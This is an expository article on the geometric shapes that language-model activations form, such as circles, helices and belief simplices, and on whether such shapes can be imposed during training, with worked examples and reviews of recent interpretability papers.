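# Geometries that language models learn unprompted, and whether they can serve as templates for imposed constraints

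## What it means for activations to have a shape, and to be given one

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It computes long lists of numbers on the way to each prediction. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have begun to study these lists geometrically, treating each one as the coordinates of a point. The points for a family of related inputs, such as the months or the numbers up to 150, often form a recognisable figure like a loop or a rippled curve. These figures arise from ordinary training, without anyone designing them. A smaller body of work builds or trains networks whose internal points must lie in a figure chosen beforehand, in the hope that such networks will be easier to interpret. If trained networks repeatedly form certain shapes without being made to,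 those shapes are the obvious candidates to impose.

### Tokens, activations and features

A model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and, through attention, from the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the current vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, a final step called the read-out compares the vector with one direction for each token in the vocabulary and turns the matches into probabilities.

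An activation is a long list of numbers, 3,072 in Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini and 5,376 in Google's Gemma3-27B. A single number in the list rarely means anything. Researchers usually work on the assumption that a property of the input, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the space, and that an activation reaching further along that direction has more of the property. There are far more features than coordinates, but they fit because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Packing features this way is called superposition. It helps only when most features are absent from most tokens, because otherwise interference between the overlapping directions cancels the gain, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains.

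Superposition alone doesn't determine where each direction goes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) hints that this placement is far from random. In concept vectors extracted from Gemma3-27B, the cosine similarity between pairs (0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction) averaged 0.032, but its standard deviation was 0.281, roughly twenty times what random directions in 5,376 dimensions would give. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more generally that two activation spaces could hold the same features, yet one would be less usable if its directions were in the wrong places.

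Some features also need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other.

### A circle in six dimensions

Take an invented model whose activations have six coordinates, and suppose that its activation for the clock hour h is

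x(h) = c + cos(30°·h)·a + sin(30°·h)·b

where c = (1, 1, −1, −1, 2, −2), a = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and b = (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Five of the twelve hours look like this:

| Hour | Activation | Position in the plane of a and b, measured from c |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | (2, 2, 0, 0, 2, −2) | (2, 0) |
| 1 | (2.37, 1.37, −0.13, −0.13, 2.5, −1.5) | (1.73, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 0, −1, −1, 3, −1) | (0, 2) |
| 6 | (0, 0, −2, −2, 2, −2) | (−2, 0) |
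| 9 | (0, 2, −1, −1, 1, −3) | (0, −2) |

All twelve points lie on a circle of radius 2 around c, inside a flat plane, because a and b are at right angles and equally long. The circle is not apparent from the middle column. Adding four thousand coordinates that stayed constant from hour to hour would not change its shape or size.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find such a plane. It picks the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variation, and so on. For the twelve hours, the first two components capture all the variance, and plotting the points along them gives a clock face, possibly rotated or mirrored because the data don't determine its orientation.

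Real activations are messier, because each one also encodes everything else about its token. Researchers therefore often average over many inputs that share a value and run PCA on the averages. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on text wrapped to a fixed width, where predicting the next line break requires a running count of characters. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Three components captured 96.8% of the variance among the averages, which lay along a helix, with two components turning as the count grew and the third rising almost steadily. Averaging makes the shape look cleaner than it is in individual tokens, where a fitted ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance.

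### Dictionaries, probes and steering

PCA is a poor match for superposition because it returns at most as many directions as there are coordinates, all at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. These directions often correspond to topics or words that a person can name. But because each dictionary entry is a straight direction, an SAE covers a curve only in pieces. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve that arranges words by the sound of their endings. The SAE broke it into more than twenty features with labels such as 'Words beginning with or containing the prefix "Port"', none of which mentions rhyme. The pieces can sometimes be reassembled; Engels and colleagues recovered circles by grouping dictionary directions that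 point in similar ways.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, fitted to predict some known property of the input. If it predicts well on new data, the property can be read from the activations.

Steering changes an activation in the middle of a run and observes the output. In a typical example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* takes the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" some concept, subtracts the average activation for a hundred unrelated nouns, multiplies the difference by a strength (usually 4), and adds the result to the residual stream at one layer. Two related methods recur in this literature. Ablation removes the part of an activation along chosen directions, and patching overwrites that part with values from another run.

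Adding a fixed vector moves the activation in a straight line, which can take it off a curved shape. In the invented model, the midpoint of the line from 12 o'clock to 6 o'clock is c, the centre of the dial, which represents no hour. Goodfire produced the same failure in a small network trained to predict images of a car on a hill. Moving the network's activations along the learned curve moved the predicted car smoothly over the slope, whereas straight-line moves passed through regions where the predicted image was garbled.

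### Three claims about a shape

"The model represents hours on a circle" can mean three things, each needing different evidence. The weakest claim is that the activations form a circle, which PCA can show. A stronger claim is that position on the circle carries information about the hour, which a probe can test. The strongest is that the model uses the circle to produce its output, which only an intervention can test.

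Todd and colleagues have evidence on all three for the character count in Llama-3.1-8B. PCA revealed the helix. A linear probe at the fifth layer recovered the count with an R² of 0.86 (1 is perfect). Ablating the three helix directions at that layer sharply increased the error in placing line breaks, while ablating three random directions barely changed it.

A shape can be present in a model's activations without the model using it. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier finding of a U-shaped curve for the numbers from 0 to 100 that turned out to have no causal role. They also found a circle of weekdays in GPT-2, yet the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions of the kind "two days from Monday", about what guessing would give. Probes can mislead in a similar way. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in their survey, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that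 probes detect correlations. A probe may find a property in an activation even if no later layer uses it. More powerful probes are more likely to mislead in this way, which is one reason to keep probes linear.

A model can also use a shape to a greater or lesser degree. Todd and colleagues went on to train the model so that its helix became cleaner, and the average line-break error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. When they patched only the cleaned helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell to 12.9. The original model does depend on those three directions, since removing them hurts its performance, but the untidiness of its helix explains little of its error. Most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the activations.

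### Ways to impose a geometry

A hard constraint is a step in the network's own computation that moves every activation into a permitted set. The normalized Transformer, or nGPT, is the clearest example. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, give its update after an attention block as

h ← Norm(h + α(h_A − h))

Here h is the activation, h_A is the block's output scaled to length one, α is a set of learned step sizes, and Norm divides a vector by its length. A matching update follows each feed-forward block. The resulting activation has length one whatever the weights are, so it lies on a sphere. A comparable proposal would confine activations to a simplex, the set of vectors whose coordinates are non-negative and add up to one.

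A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss. Todd and colleagues used one to produce the cleaner helix. They assigned each count a point on an ideal helix and penalised the squared distance between that point and the count's average activation. A second term controlled how widely individual tokens scattered around the average. They used no loss on the model's predictions. After training, the ideal helix accounted for 93% of the variance, up from 69%, so the fit was closer but, as expected with a penalty, not exact.

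Another weakness of penalties is that training may satisfy them in unintended ways. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models with a penalty that pushed activations in the first half of the network to right angles with the read-out. Six of eight runs collapsed, because the easiest way to have no component along the read-out was to discard dimensions. When Oskin instead built one fixed rotation into the middle of the network, seven of eight runs succeeded. There were few runs, and four of nine ordinary runs with no penalty also failed, so the training recipe accounts for some of the failures. Still, the difference between two successes and seven is hard to attribute to chance alone.

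The third route is to fix coordinates, which means deciding before training which ones will hold a given concept. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, reserved 16 of Phi-3-Mini's 3,072 coordinates as flags for five concepts (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming). During training, they first wrote the correct flag values into the activations by hand, then stopped and penalised the model for wrong values. On a much smaller scale, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained networks to compress and reconstruct colours, with "red" assigned to the point (1, 0, 0, 0). Both papers used penalties to put the concepts in place, and Fraser and Wielopolski also used a hard rule to keep all activations on a sphere. Fixing coordinates determines where a concept goes, while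 "hard" and "soft" describe how strictly a rule binds, so one network can combine them.

### What a known geometry buys, and what it costs

Imposing a shape lets researchers know in advance where to find a concept. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Oskin compared two models that differed only in their random seed and found their internal concepts in frames about 90° apart, no more alike than unrelated ones, so anyone who has mapped the first model has to start again on the second. Fraser and Wielopolski labelled about 0.09% of their training examples, and in all 60 runs red ended up where they had chosen to put it. They could then delete red by zeroing the weights of one coordinate. In their first version this also damaged cyan, and the deletion became clean only after they added a penalty that pushed every other colour off the red axis.

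Finding one place where a model stores a concept does not rule out others. When Ye and Cui overwrote their flags, the model's stories changed to match, so the model was using the flags. But probes on the remaining 3,056 coordinates detected the five concepts with 71.9% accuracy on average, compared with 82.3% for the whole activation before training. A monitor that watched only the flags would miss whatever the model does with the other coordinates.

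The most visible drawback of imposing a shape is worse prediction. Ye and Cui measured this as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is left choosing among. Perplexity rose from 11.04 with no reserved coordinates to 11.16 with 16, 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128, which is only 4% of the space. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream into two parts and restricted the mixing between attention heads; their most interpretable setting raised the loss by 8% in a model of 29 million parameters. Whether this worsening grows with model size matters more than how large it is in small models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report an encouraging result in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They inserted a layer of named concepts before the read-out and found a small, fixed offset across three orders of magnitude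 of training compute. However, their method constrains how concepts feed the output and does not prescribe a shape.

Imposing a geometry can speed up or slow down training. nGPT reached the same loss as its unconstrained counterpart with about half the training tokens. But it also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg did not test every component separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the sphere.

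It is harder to notice when a constraint leaves less room for features. Oskin also trained models in which every layer had to align with the read-out. In the first phase of the network, the effective number of dimensions in use fell from about twenty-five to fourteen, while perplexity and scores on two standard language benchmarks stayed within the normal range. Unchanged scores are therefore weak evidence that a constraint did no harm.

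### The whole space, or one feature

The sphere in nGPT and the helix in Llama-3.1-8B are both imposed geometries, but they differ in how much of the activation space they constrain. The sphere is a whole-space constraint that applies to every activation, whatever the token is about. The helix is a single-feature template, a shape found in a trained model and copied into a target for a few directions, leaving thousands of others unconstrained.

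Each of the clock's twelve activations has length 4. Dividing them all by 4 puts them on a sphere of radius one, where they still form a circle, now of radius one half. Constraining activations to the sphere therefore allows the clock but does nothing to produce it, because twelve vectors of length one pointing in arbitrary directions would satisfy the constraint equally well. A template does specify where the hours go, but somebody must first have discovered the shape and must have labelled examples to train with.

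Learned shapes are a natural guide to what to impose, but there are many of them. Goodfire's list includes loops for months, curves for years, a surface of hue, saturation and lightness in image models, and the tree of life on a complicated manifold in a genomic model. This variety comes from the data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle of months to how often two months appear together, which depends only on the interval between them. Concepts with other statistics take other forms. Apollo Research considers it plausible that there is no general theory of these shapes, only a "hodge-podge" of separate explanations. Templates for single features could still work in that case, because each needs only one shape. A constraint on the whole space has to accommodate all the shapes at once, and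 it is not obvious that a reader could still learn much from a rule loose enough to do so.

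## Belief simplices in transformers trained on hidden Markov models

Researchers derived the shape of belief simplices from computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction, and then trained small transformers to see whether the shape would appear in their activations. Researchers usually work in the other order, finding a shape in a trained network and then looking for an explanation.

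The training data come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between states nobody can observe and emits a token at each move. To predict the next token well, an observer must track how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. The list of these probabilities is called the belief state. With three hidden states, the possible lists form a triangle.

### Updating a belief by hand

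*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a small example, the Zero-One-Random process, whose output repeats a pattern of 0, 1 and a random bit. The process emits 0 in state S0 and moves to S1, emits 1 in S1 and moves to SR, then emits 0 or 1 with equal probability in SR and returns to S0.

Each token x has a matrix T(x). The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting from state i, emits x and moves to state j. With the states in the order S0, S1, SR, the matrices are

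```
T(0) =  0    1    0        T(1) =  0    0    0
        0    0    0                0    0    1
        1/2  0    0                1/2  0    0
```

If the row vector η is the current belief, the belief after token x is

η' = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

where the final 1 stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is simply the sum of the numerator's entries. This is Bayes' rule. Multiplying by T(x) keeps only the moves that could have emitted x, and dividing makes the probabilities add up to one again. The denominator is also the probability of seeing x in the first place.

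Someone who starts watching at a random moment has the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) over the states (S0, S1, SR). Suppose the first token is 1. S0 never emits a 1, so its third of the probability is eliminated. All of S1's third moves to SR, and half of SR's third moves to S0. That gives ηT(1) = (1/6, 0, 1/3), which sums to 1/2, so dividing by 1/2 gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the second token is also 1, the process must now be in S0, because only SR could have emitted that token and SR always moves to S0.

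Carrying on in this way produces seven beliefs and no more:

| Tokens seen | Belief over (S0, S1, SR) | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 |

In a triangle with one corner per state, a belief's distance from each side is proportional to the probability of the state at the opposite corner. The starting belief is in the middle, and certainty is at the corners:

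```
            o  SR (after 01)
           / \
          /   \
after 1  o     \
        /       \
       /  start  \
      /     o     \
     /             \
    /               \
   o--------o--o-----o
   11       10 0     00
   S0                S1
```

In computational mechanics, the mixed-state presentation joins these points with arrows, one from each point for each token that can follow. It is itself a hidden Markov model whose states are beliefs. The predictor has seven states, compared with the generator's three, because it also has to infer the generator's current state.

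Three of the seven beliefs (at the start, after 10 and after 01) assign equal probability to 0 and 1 for the next token, but they differ in their predictions for later tokens. After 01, the token after next is certainly 0. After 10, it is either certain to be 1 or equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the next token. A network that merged these beliefs would predict the next token equally well but would do worse on later predictions.

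### The Mess3 fractal

The main experiment by Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. An observer who sees only the tokens never becomes certain which state the process is in. In their version, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token belonging to its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

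From the uniform belief, an A leads to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Every longer history can give a new point. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, pulled towards one corner. Repeating these three maps produces a fractal.

The transformer had four layers, 64-dimensional activations and a context of ten tokens. It was trained only to predict the next token, not the hidden states. Shai and colleagues ran every possible input through it, calculated the exact belief b for each, and fitted a linear regression b ≈ Wa + c from the last-layer activation a. The regression identified a plane in the 64-dimensional space. Projected onto that plane, the activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

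A regression from 64 coordinates has some freedom to fit an expected shape, so the controls matter. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its link to the tokens, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error hardly changed. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. A chance fit is implausible because there are 59,049 possible ten-token inputs and only 64 coordinates.

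Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though, because the belief is an exact linear function of the next-token probabilities. Any representation that encodes those probabilities linearly will therefore also show the fractal, even if it carries no further information about the hidden states.

### Beliefs beyond the next token

The Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) process separates the two explanations. It emits two random bits, then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. Five hidden states are enough to generate it: one before the first bit, two that store the first bit, and two that store the coming result. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the process is can hold 36 different beliefs, which lie in a four-dimensional simplex. Many of these beliefs give the same odds for the next bit.

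The transformer kept the beliefs distinct. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between beliefs in the transformer's representation with the distances between the true beliefs and found an R² of 0.95. The transformer's distances matched those between next-token distributions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. This comparison is much better evidence that the transformer represents belief states than the more striking Mess3 picture.

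But Shai and colleagues found the geometry only when they joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. No single layer contained it, including the last. The last layer has to supply only the next-token probabilities, so it can drop a distinction that matters later, as long as earlier layers keep it where later tokens can attend to it. This complicates any plan to copy the simplex into a new network, because a constraint at one layer would impose a shape that this network didn't form in any single layer.

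Good prediction also doesn't require the geometry to be linear. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly, but its belief states can't be read out linearly. The theory alone therefore doesn't guarantee a linear simplex, though ordinary training tends to produce one.

### An approximate simplex, built in stages

Exact belief updating is sequential, since each belief comes from the one before. Attention instead combines all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 copes with this. For each earlier token, attention adds an arrow pointing towards that token's corner of the triangle. The arrows shrink by a constant factor for every step back in the text.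 In effect, attention starts from the average belief and adds the correction that each token would justify on its own:

Pr(S) + Σ [Pr(S | token) − Pr(S)]

where S is the current hidden state and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The result is a fractal, but the wrong one. The feed-forward block that follows then bends it into the correct belief geometry. Piotrowski and colleagues could see the final triangle with PCA, which can rotate a cloud of points but cannot stretch or skew it as a regression can, so the match in shape is not an artefact of the fitting.

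The sum can fall outside the triangle. With the 2024 settings for Mess3, two As in a row would give state A a "probability" of about 1.29. Constraining every stage of the computation to the simplex of true beliefs would rule out this intermediate step and force the network to find another method.

Even the final activations may settle near the exact beliefs without reaching them. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, repeated the Mess3 experiment with 16 random seeds and ten times as many training steps. The error in the recovered beliefs kept falling, roughly as a power law, alongside the prediction error. In a single run a hundred times longer than the original, the belief error eventually rose and seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size can't compute the exact beliefs, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training converges on a nearby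 arrangement that it can compute. One run is weak evidence, but if the suggestion is right, an exact simplex is a slightly idealised version of the learned shape.

### Quantum and post-quantum beliefs

A simplex has finitely many corners, one for each hidden state. Some token sequences would take infinitely many hidden states to model, yet a short vector is enough to predict them. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) studied how neural networks represent such data in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*.

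The trick is to keep the update rule and drop the requirement that the entries of η and T(x) are probabilities. Entries may be negative, as long as every sequence of tokens still gets a valid probability. The vector η then no longer lists the chances of hidden states, but it still contains everything that the past reveals about the future. The set of possible beliefs can have a different outline:

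- A classical belief is a point in a simplex, and the corners are the only states of certainty.
- A quantum belief describes the state of a quantum memory. For the smallest such memory, a qubit, the possible beliefs fill a ball, and every point on the surface is a state of certainty.
- A post-quantum belief lies in some other convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set comes from a mathematical theory more general than quantum mechanics.

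"Quantum" describes only the mathematics of the smallest model that generates the data. The networks are ordinary software trained on ordinary strings of tokens.

In the Bloch Walk process, which has four tokens, the beliefs lie in a disc that cuts through the ball of possible qubit states. The observer's belief starts at the centre. With the experiment's settings, a first token 0 moves it up by 0.27 of the radius, and a second takes it to 0.51. From the centre, token 1 moves it down, and tokens 2 and 3 move it sideways. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states generates this process, but two numbers are enough to locate any belief. The Moon process has neither a finite hidden Markov model nor a finite quantum model, but it has a three-dimensional post-quantum model whose beliefs lie along curved pieces.

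Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, which read tokens one at a time and carry a memory forward. Despite their very different architectures, all of them formed the disc for Bloch Walk and the curves for Moon, whereas networks with random weights did not. For a transformer and an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates on its memory, they also compared the angles between pairs of beliefs. The recovered angles matched the theoretical ones with R² between 0.99 and 1.00. Against a classical approximation that remembers only the last three tokens, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon. This comparison is slightly uneven because the classical model had to be an approximation, and all the experiments used the same random seed.

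These results don't show that a network confined to a simplex would fail on such data. A disc fits inside a triangle, so the Bloch Walk beliefs could be stored there without loss. But it would be wrong to read the three coordinates as the probabilities of three hidden states, because no three-state model generates the tokens.

### One large simplex or several small ones

Size is a more practical problem. A simplex over n hidden states has n − 1 dimensions, and Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that for board games or natural language, n − 1 would exceed the width of the residual stream. Any such geometry in a language model must be compressed, including the belief geometry that *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports in pretrained models. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that small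 transformers learn one form of compression on their own.

Suppose the data come from two independent machines with two hidden states each. They have four joint states, so a joint belief is a point in a tetrahedron and needs three dimensions. If an observer assigns probabilities (0.8, 0.2) to one machine's states and (0.3, 0.7) to the other's, the joint belief is the four products (0.24, 0.56, 0.06, 0.14). The first two products sum to 0.8, and the first and third sum to 0.3. These two sums carry all the information, and their possible values fill a square.

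The saving grows quickly with the number of machines, or factors. For five factors with three states each, the count is

joint: 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 242 dimensions

factored: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

The experiment used three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. A Bloch Walk has no three-state hidden Markov model, but its belief vector has three entries, so the arithmetic is the same as for Mess3. Each combination of the five outputs became one token in a vocabulary of 432, and nothing indicated that a token had parts.

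Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the activations. After training, it took 11, close to the 10 predicted for a factored representation; a joint representation would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 coordinates, too few to hold the full joint geometry, so Shai and colleagues repeated the 2026 experiment with up to 480 coordinates. The larger networks also learned factored representations.

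The factors occupied nearly separate subspaces. Shai and colleagues isolated each factor by varying its output while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions of the individual subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12, so they overlapped somewhat. The separation began before the first layer, in the embedding, the table that gives each token its initial vector. The embedding had about 12 significant directions, the number needed to code the five outputs independently.

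A two-dimensional simplex is a triangle, so a square is not a simplex. With several factors, the geometry is a product of smaller shapes, here three triangles and two discs. The closest template would be a set of small blocks side by side, each with its own constraint. One large simplex would match the joint representation, which these networks did not use.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) used patching to test whether a network relies on its separate beliefs. They trained transformers on data from two agents that respond to each other's tokens, then replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the prediction that exact updating would give for the edited belief. Patching worked less well on some of the other processes they tried. Where it works this well, separate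 subspaces let a researcher change one belief at a time, which is much of the purpose of imposing a geometry.

### When factoring fails or costs accuracy

The factors don't have to be independent. Shai and colleagues also built a chain in which each factor's behaviour depended on the outputs of the factors before it, and the trained network again used about 10 dimensions. Factoring loses no information as long as the observer can use each token to update its belief about each factor separately.

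Noise breaks that condition. Suppose there are two hidden bits, with all four combinations equally likely, and each token reports both, but half of all tokens are replaced by a random report. If the token reads "0, 0", the exact probability that both bits are 0 is 0.625, and the probability that both are 1 is 0.125. Each bit on its own is 0 with probability 0.75, so multiplying the separate beliefs gives 0.5625 for both bits being 0 and 0.0625 for both being 1. The factored version halves the chance that both bits are 1 because it loses the information that the report is either right about both bits or random.

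In the 2026 experiments, Shai and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 50% of tokens at random. At every noise level, the network's activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even where that hurt its predictions. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to the factored form. With more noise, the network slowly added dimensions and its predictions improved, but even at 50% its activations resembled the factored geometry more than the joint one. A hard factored constraint would suit the early phase of training but block the later expansion, so how much it hurt predictions would depend on how strongly the factors are entangled in the data.

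The tendency toward compact factoring is also weaker in other architectures. In a simple recurrent network with 32 coordinates, about 10 dimensions captured 95% of the variance, but with 64 coordinates it took about 16. In LSTMs with 32 coordinates, the variance was spread across dimensions in a similar way.

The belief geometry also depends on which tokens are hidden. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on two interacting agents, once with both agents' tokens visible and once with one agent's hidden. In theory, hiding one agent's tokens raises the belief dimension from 8 to about 22, because the observer can no longer keep the two beliefs separate. In the trained networks, the dimension rose from 16 to 27 on average, with an increase in all ten comparisons. These counts miss any features stored in superposition, so the increase is more informative than the exact values.

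Most of what produces natural text is unobserved, so clean factors may be rarer there than in these experiments. A designer who wanted to impose separate blocks would have to choose their number and sizes without knowing the true generator. Even a known process can often be divided into factors in more than one way, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which division a transformer tends to learn.

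## The search for belief geometry in large language models

In the experiments on hidden Markov models, researchers could calculate the correct belief for every input, but nobody knows the hidden states of ordinary text. Researchers looking for simplices in a language model must therefore either work without a known target or use text constructed to have known hidden states.

### Looking for triangles in Gemma-2-9B

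Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B without a target. If the model tracks a variable with three possible values, a few SAE features (the directions in an SAE's dictionary) should together span the plane of a triangle. The search had three steps:

1. Levinson took the 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 20 and sorted them into clusters whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, once with 512 clusters and once with 768.
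2. For each candidate cluster, Levinson ran web text through the model and added up what the cluster's features contributed to each activation. A network called AANet then described the resulting points as mixtures of a few extreme points, the corners of a simplex. Fits with two to seven corners showed when extra corners stopped helping much.
3. Levinson kept clusters that needed at least three corners, since two corners make a segment, which is no different from an ordinary linear feature.

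This left 13 clusters of 4 to 26 features each, 11 with three corners and two with four. Levinson also sorted the features at random into clusters of matching sizes, and three of these passed the same screen. So the first step finds more simplex-like groups than random sorting does, though chance alone can produce some.

A trial on a small transformer is a similar reason for caution. Levinson trained it on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, and the method found a separate cluster for each, with an average R² of 0.61 between cluster and belief. The Bloch Walk clusters scored 0.55 and 0.58, so a cluster can carry information about beliefs that lie in a disc, which has no corners.

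### Tiling artifacts and the barycentric test

SAE features often divide up a range of contexts. One SAE, for example, broke the curve of rhymes into more than twenty pieces. Three features that respond to three kinds of context will pull the activations toward the corners of a triangle, whether or not the model weighs those contexts against each other. Levinson calls this triangle a tiling artifact.

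The test for belief geometry uses barycentric coordinates, which describe a point as a weighted average of the corners of a shape. In a triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the point (3, 2) has barycentric coordinates (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because 0.5 × (0, 0) + 0.3 × (10, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 10) = (3, 2). In a belief simplex, the weights are the probabilities of the hidden states.

Suppose a word has probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on which of three states the text is in. The belief (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) gives it a probability of 0.50, while (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) gives 0.34. Both beliefs have the same first coordinate, so that coordinate alone can't predict the word's probability. If the triangle is only a tiling artifact, the best single feature should predict as well as the full position in the triangle.

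Levinson chose the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most and fitted linear models to predict their log-probabilities, using either the barycentric coordinates or a single SAE feature. A cluster passed if the coordinates predicted consistently better than the best single feature across the 50 tokens. Levinson ran the test separately on points near the corners and points in the interior. The interior test is more informative, because near a corner one specialised feature may be enough for the prediction.

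Five of the 13 clusters passed at least one version:

| Cluster | SAE features | Tokens won near corners | Tokens won in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not scored |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not scored |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not scored |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not scored |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Three random clusters | 17, 47, 51 | 0–22% | 0% | 0.150–0.358 |

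Levinson writes that no random cluster passed, but the caption of the results table says that one passed in the interior. The numbers in the table agree with the text. A cluster needs a p-value close to zero to pass, but the random clusters have p-values of at least 0.977 near the corners and 1.00 in the interior.

Still, three random clusters make a small control group. If five passes were distributed at random among 16 clusters, there would be about a 29% chance that none went to these three. The coordinates also have an advantage. A triangle has two free coordinates, each computed from all the features in the cluster, so they can outperform any single feature by combining information that no single feature has. Levinson raises this possibility for 512_181, the cluster with the most consistent result, whose features respond to things as different as legal principles, social inequality and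 programming syntax. This advantage doesn't guarantee a pass, since the random clusters had it too and failed, but a comparison with the best pair of features would have been fairer.

### The cluster that could also be steered

Levinson then pushed activations toward each corner and asked another language model to judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The test was meaningful only for clusters where the judge could recognise ordinary text from at least two corners, which was true of eight of the 13. Cluster 768_596 had the highest score, 0.419. The other seven scored between 0.118 and 0.356, all below the best random cluster's score.

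Levinson stresses that 768_596 is the only cluster where prediction and steering agree. However, the other four clusters that passed the prediction test never qualified for steering, so no other cluster could have succeeded at both.

The corners of 768_596 supposedly stand for third-person, first-person and second-person language. Of the 10,536 examples near a corner, 8,258 were near the second-person one, yet the judge recognised its text only about 7% of the time. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex, probably a default state that many tokens share. Steering worked mainly between the other two corners. With only two usable corners, the triangle is close to a segment, which Levinson had excluded as no different from a linear feature. The description of the corners is also doubtful, because the features that dominate the first-person and third-person corners have automatically generated labels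 about charitable donations and code.

### Text with a known hidden state

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, supplied the missing target by hiding a variable in the text. A small Gemma model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea could calculate the correct belief at every token because he or she knew how the direction changed and what probabilities Gemma gave each token under each direction.

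A 110-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on these documents learned to track the variable. A linear probe recovered the belief with an R² of 0.49. But a probe on a second transformer, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the eight kinds of text, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of the ring.

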